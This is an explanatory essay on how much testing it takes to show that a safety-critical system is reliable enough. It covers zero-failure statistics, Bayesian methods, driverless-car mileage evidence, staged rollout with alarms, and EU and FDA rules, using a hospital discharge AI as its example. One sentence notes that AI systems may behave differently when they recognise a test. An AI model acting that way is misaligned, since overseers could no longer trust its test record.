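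| Cost of a failure, per unit gained | Break-even failure rate | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A good system can easily fail this test. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000.

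The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the system is safe enough. The limit is also a poor figure to use in an expected-cost calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. Suppose a hospital's current procedure fails in 2 of every 10,000 cases, and a new one has had no failures in 10,000. The new procedure's upper limit is 3 in 10,000, so a hospital comparing the two figures would keep the current procedure. But if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the new procedure's expected failure rate is about 1 in 10,000.

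### Failures too rare to test for

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers aircraft systems that must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

They calculated what somebody with no prior opinion about the failure rate could learn from a clean test. After t hours without a failure, the probability of going another s hours without one is

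t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has even odds of lasting that long again. A tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours would first need to run the system for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without a failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close this gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

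Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, they calculated an average wait of over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. They allow an exception for systems that can run much faster in testing than in use. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years.

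The hospital's system is closer to this exception, because it makes one recommendation per patient and could process thousands of old records in a day. But Butler and Finelli point out that the tester must also determine whether each answer was right. The number of patients with known outcomes will probably limit the hospital's testing more than computing time will.

### Evidence from outside the test

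Littlewood and Strigini accept that a tester can have evidence beyond the test results. For example, a simple design, or a small change to a proven one, gives some reason to expect few faults. A developer's record with similar products helps less than one might hope. If a method has produced 10 successful systems out of 10, someone with no prior opinion of the method should give the next system an 11/12 chance of success. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is far too high for a use that can tolerate only one failure in 10,000 cases.

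Another response is to limit the harm. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed greater safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. A hospital could have a nurse phone every discharged patient the next day. If these calls reduced the harm from each failure from 10,000 units to 1,000, the break-even rate would rise to 1 in 1,000 and the test would need only 3,000 cases without a failure.

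A backup that catches 99 of every 100 failures would reduce a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini caution against assuming that a second piece of software would achieve this reduction. In experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for any program.

Bayesian inference can combine prior evidence with test results. The tester starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after the test. However, few testers can justify a complete prior, and when a test has no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can largely determine the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the tester to state only her confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no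 higher than an engineering goal, ε. Many priors fit that statement, and their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

After n cases without a failure, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above the claimed limit, p. The confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

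Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the developers aimed for 1 in a million.

| Confidence before the test that the system meets the goal | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

Starting from even odds, the hospital needs almost as many cases as the rule of three requires. Starting at 90% cuts the number by three quarters, to 7,500, but those cases only reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. Most of the assurance comes from the prior, so the hospital needs a good reason for choosing it. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved to be free of safety faults. For a new language model, it is hard to see where such a record would come from.

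The method is also very sensitive to failures. To support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles of driving, compared with 1.15 billion if the tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

Simulation can produce dangerous situations much more often than they happen in reality. Suppose a pedestrian steps out of the dark on one car journey in 100,000, and a simulated car hits the pedestrian in 10 of 10,000 such scenes. The estimated rate of these collisions is 1/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 100 million journeys. The estimate requires a realistic simulation and an accurate figure for how often the situation occurs. It also leaves out situations that nobody thought to simulate. If those happen once in a million journeys and the car crashes in half of them, they cause 50 times as many crashes as the simulated situation.

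### Driverless cars

In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The report calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. This is the rule of three again, since 3 / 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. Showing that they were 20% better would take nearly 5 billion miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles (Fortune, 2016). The report concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

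Waymo, which has published the most driverless mileage of the companies in these comparisons, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June. It calculated that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

Waymo's mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not answer RAND's question. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo's published comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries, and the software in its cars changed over those miles.

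The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because such crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo's detailed figures to December 2025 cover 171 million miles. Its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 38 over the same distance. The upper 95% limit for a count of 3 is 7.75, about a fifth of the human figure.

The result of the comparison depends heavily on which human drivers are used. According to Waymo, people have 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.98 in Phoenix, while its own cars have 0.77 and 0.58. A comparison with a national average could therefore be badly wrong. Waymo uses police records from the same areas, leaves out motorways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of such crashes that nobody reports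 to the police, but does not adjust the rate for serious injuries in this way.

An outside check found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), and researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. If people fail to report many crashes they should, the true difference is larger.

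IIHS's president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale". Quartz (2026) reports that analysts worry the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore support using the cars on such roads, but are weak evidence that they would be safe on snowy country roads.

RAND was right that no company could collect this evidence before putting cars on public roads. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes how only widespread use can resolve the remaining uncertainty, even though that uncertainty is a reason against widespread use. It proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback after release and the company's safety culture.

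### What breaks the inference

The rule of three assumes independent cases. Suppose the hospital's 30,000 patients came from 10 wards, and the most likely fault is a mismatch with a ward's equipment that would affect every patient there. The hospital has then tested only 10 independent cases and cannot rule out that a quarter of all wards would have the fault. Copies of one AI model can also share a fault, so 100 hospitals using the same system may all miss the same kind of patient in the same week.

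A safety record is also weaker evidence when conditions change. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, which is enough under their method if the tester began 90% confident that it was 100 times safer than a human driver. If the company then wants to use the car in a second city, the additional miles required depend on how sure the tester is that the second city is no more dangerous. The car needs none if she is certain, about 19 million if she is 99% sure, and about 170 million if she is 80% sure. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because her initial confidence that the car was 100 times safer applied only to the first city.

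The same calculation applies after a software update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version needs some road testing. A hospital whose supplier updates a language model every few months may never complete 30,000 cases on one version. It could ask the supplier to keep each version available for longer, or limit the potential harm so that a shorter test is enough.

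Rare cases can be missing from the test. If a condition affects one patient in 50,000, a random sample of 30,000 has a 55% chance of containing nobody with it. The limit on the overall failure rate still holds, because always failing on such patients would add only 1 failure in 50,000 cases. The missing cases matter if failures on those patients are much worse than the average failure, or if the sample was not random. For example, a test that excluded patients with incomplete records would provide no evidence about unconscious patients who arrive without identification.

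Poor records of past failures can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car's planned action. If the log records four monitor failures but not whether each was a needless intervention or a failure to intervene, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Failures can be hard to label because, when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out whether the car would have crashed without braking.

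AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case a clean test record is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

### Stages, alarms and rollback

Since some uncertainty will remain, the hospital can limit how many patients are exposed to the system while it gathers evidence. It could begin with a silent trial, then show the recommendations on one ward where a doctor confirms every discharge, and later add other wards. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues that bases each expansion on the safe operation observed so far.

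Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough size for each stage. After 3,000 cases without a failure, somebody with no prior opinion should expect a 90% chance of no failure in the next 333, since 3,000 / 3,333 = 0.9. Each stage could therefore add about a ninth as many cases as the system has already handled. When a failure happens, the hospital can stop before it exposes many more patients. Staging does not make the system itself any safer, and the chance of going from 3,000 cases to 30,000 without a failure is still only 10%.

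The hospital should write down its stopping rule before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 30,000 cases without a failure, then extends the test to 47,400 when it sees one failure and to 63,000 when it sees two. These extensions give a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 three chances to pass, and raise its probability of passing from 5% to about 9%. Each test size would be right only if the hospital had fixed it and the number of failures allowed in advance. The rule should also state which failures would end the test immediately.

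After the launch, the hospital needs to notice if the system gets worse. In the low-risk band, it expects 20 deteriorations among 740 patients sent home. At 37, admitting the whole band would cost no more than sending it home. The hospital could adopt this alarm rule:

if 30 or more of the 740 deteriorate, stop using the system for discharges and investigate

If the risk is still 2.7%, chance alone triggers the alarm in about 2% of such groups. If the risk has risen to 5%, the alarm has about a 90% chance of going off in the first group of 740. Lowering the limit to 25 would detect smaller changes but cause many more false alarms.

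The rule works only if the hospital finds out about patients who deteriorate at home or seek care elsewhere. That may take weeks, so the hospital should also monitor the system's output. The harmful update in an earlier section would have raised the number of patients sent home from 740 to 952 per 1,000, and staff could have noticed that increase long before they knew any outcomes.

An alarm is of little use unless the hospital has something to fall back on, so it should keep the previous version ready to run, along with a procedure that does not need the AI, and practise switching to each. Admitting the whole low band during a false alarm would add 340 units of loss per 1,000 patients, so the hospital can tolerate an occasional one. Rollback can't undo a discharge that has already harmed somebody, so actions with irreversible effects need more testing before their first use.

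### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them appropriately accurate and to state their level of accuracy in the instructions. Developers must also design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the developer described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, including many medical devices.

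In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that the riskiest medical devices are safe and effective before they go on sale. For many others, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. There is no general rule on human oversight, but since 2016 the law has exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis of each recommendation. A change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a maker's plan for future changes, including how the maker will test them. The maker can then make those changes without applying again.

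Neither law sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of test cases for AI systems in general. A system can therefore meet the legal requirements without the 30,000 clean test cases that a particular hospital would need, given its costs.
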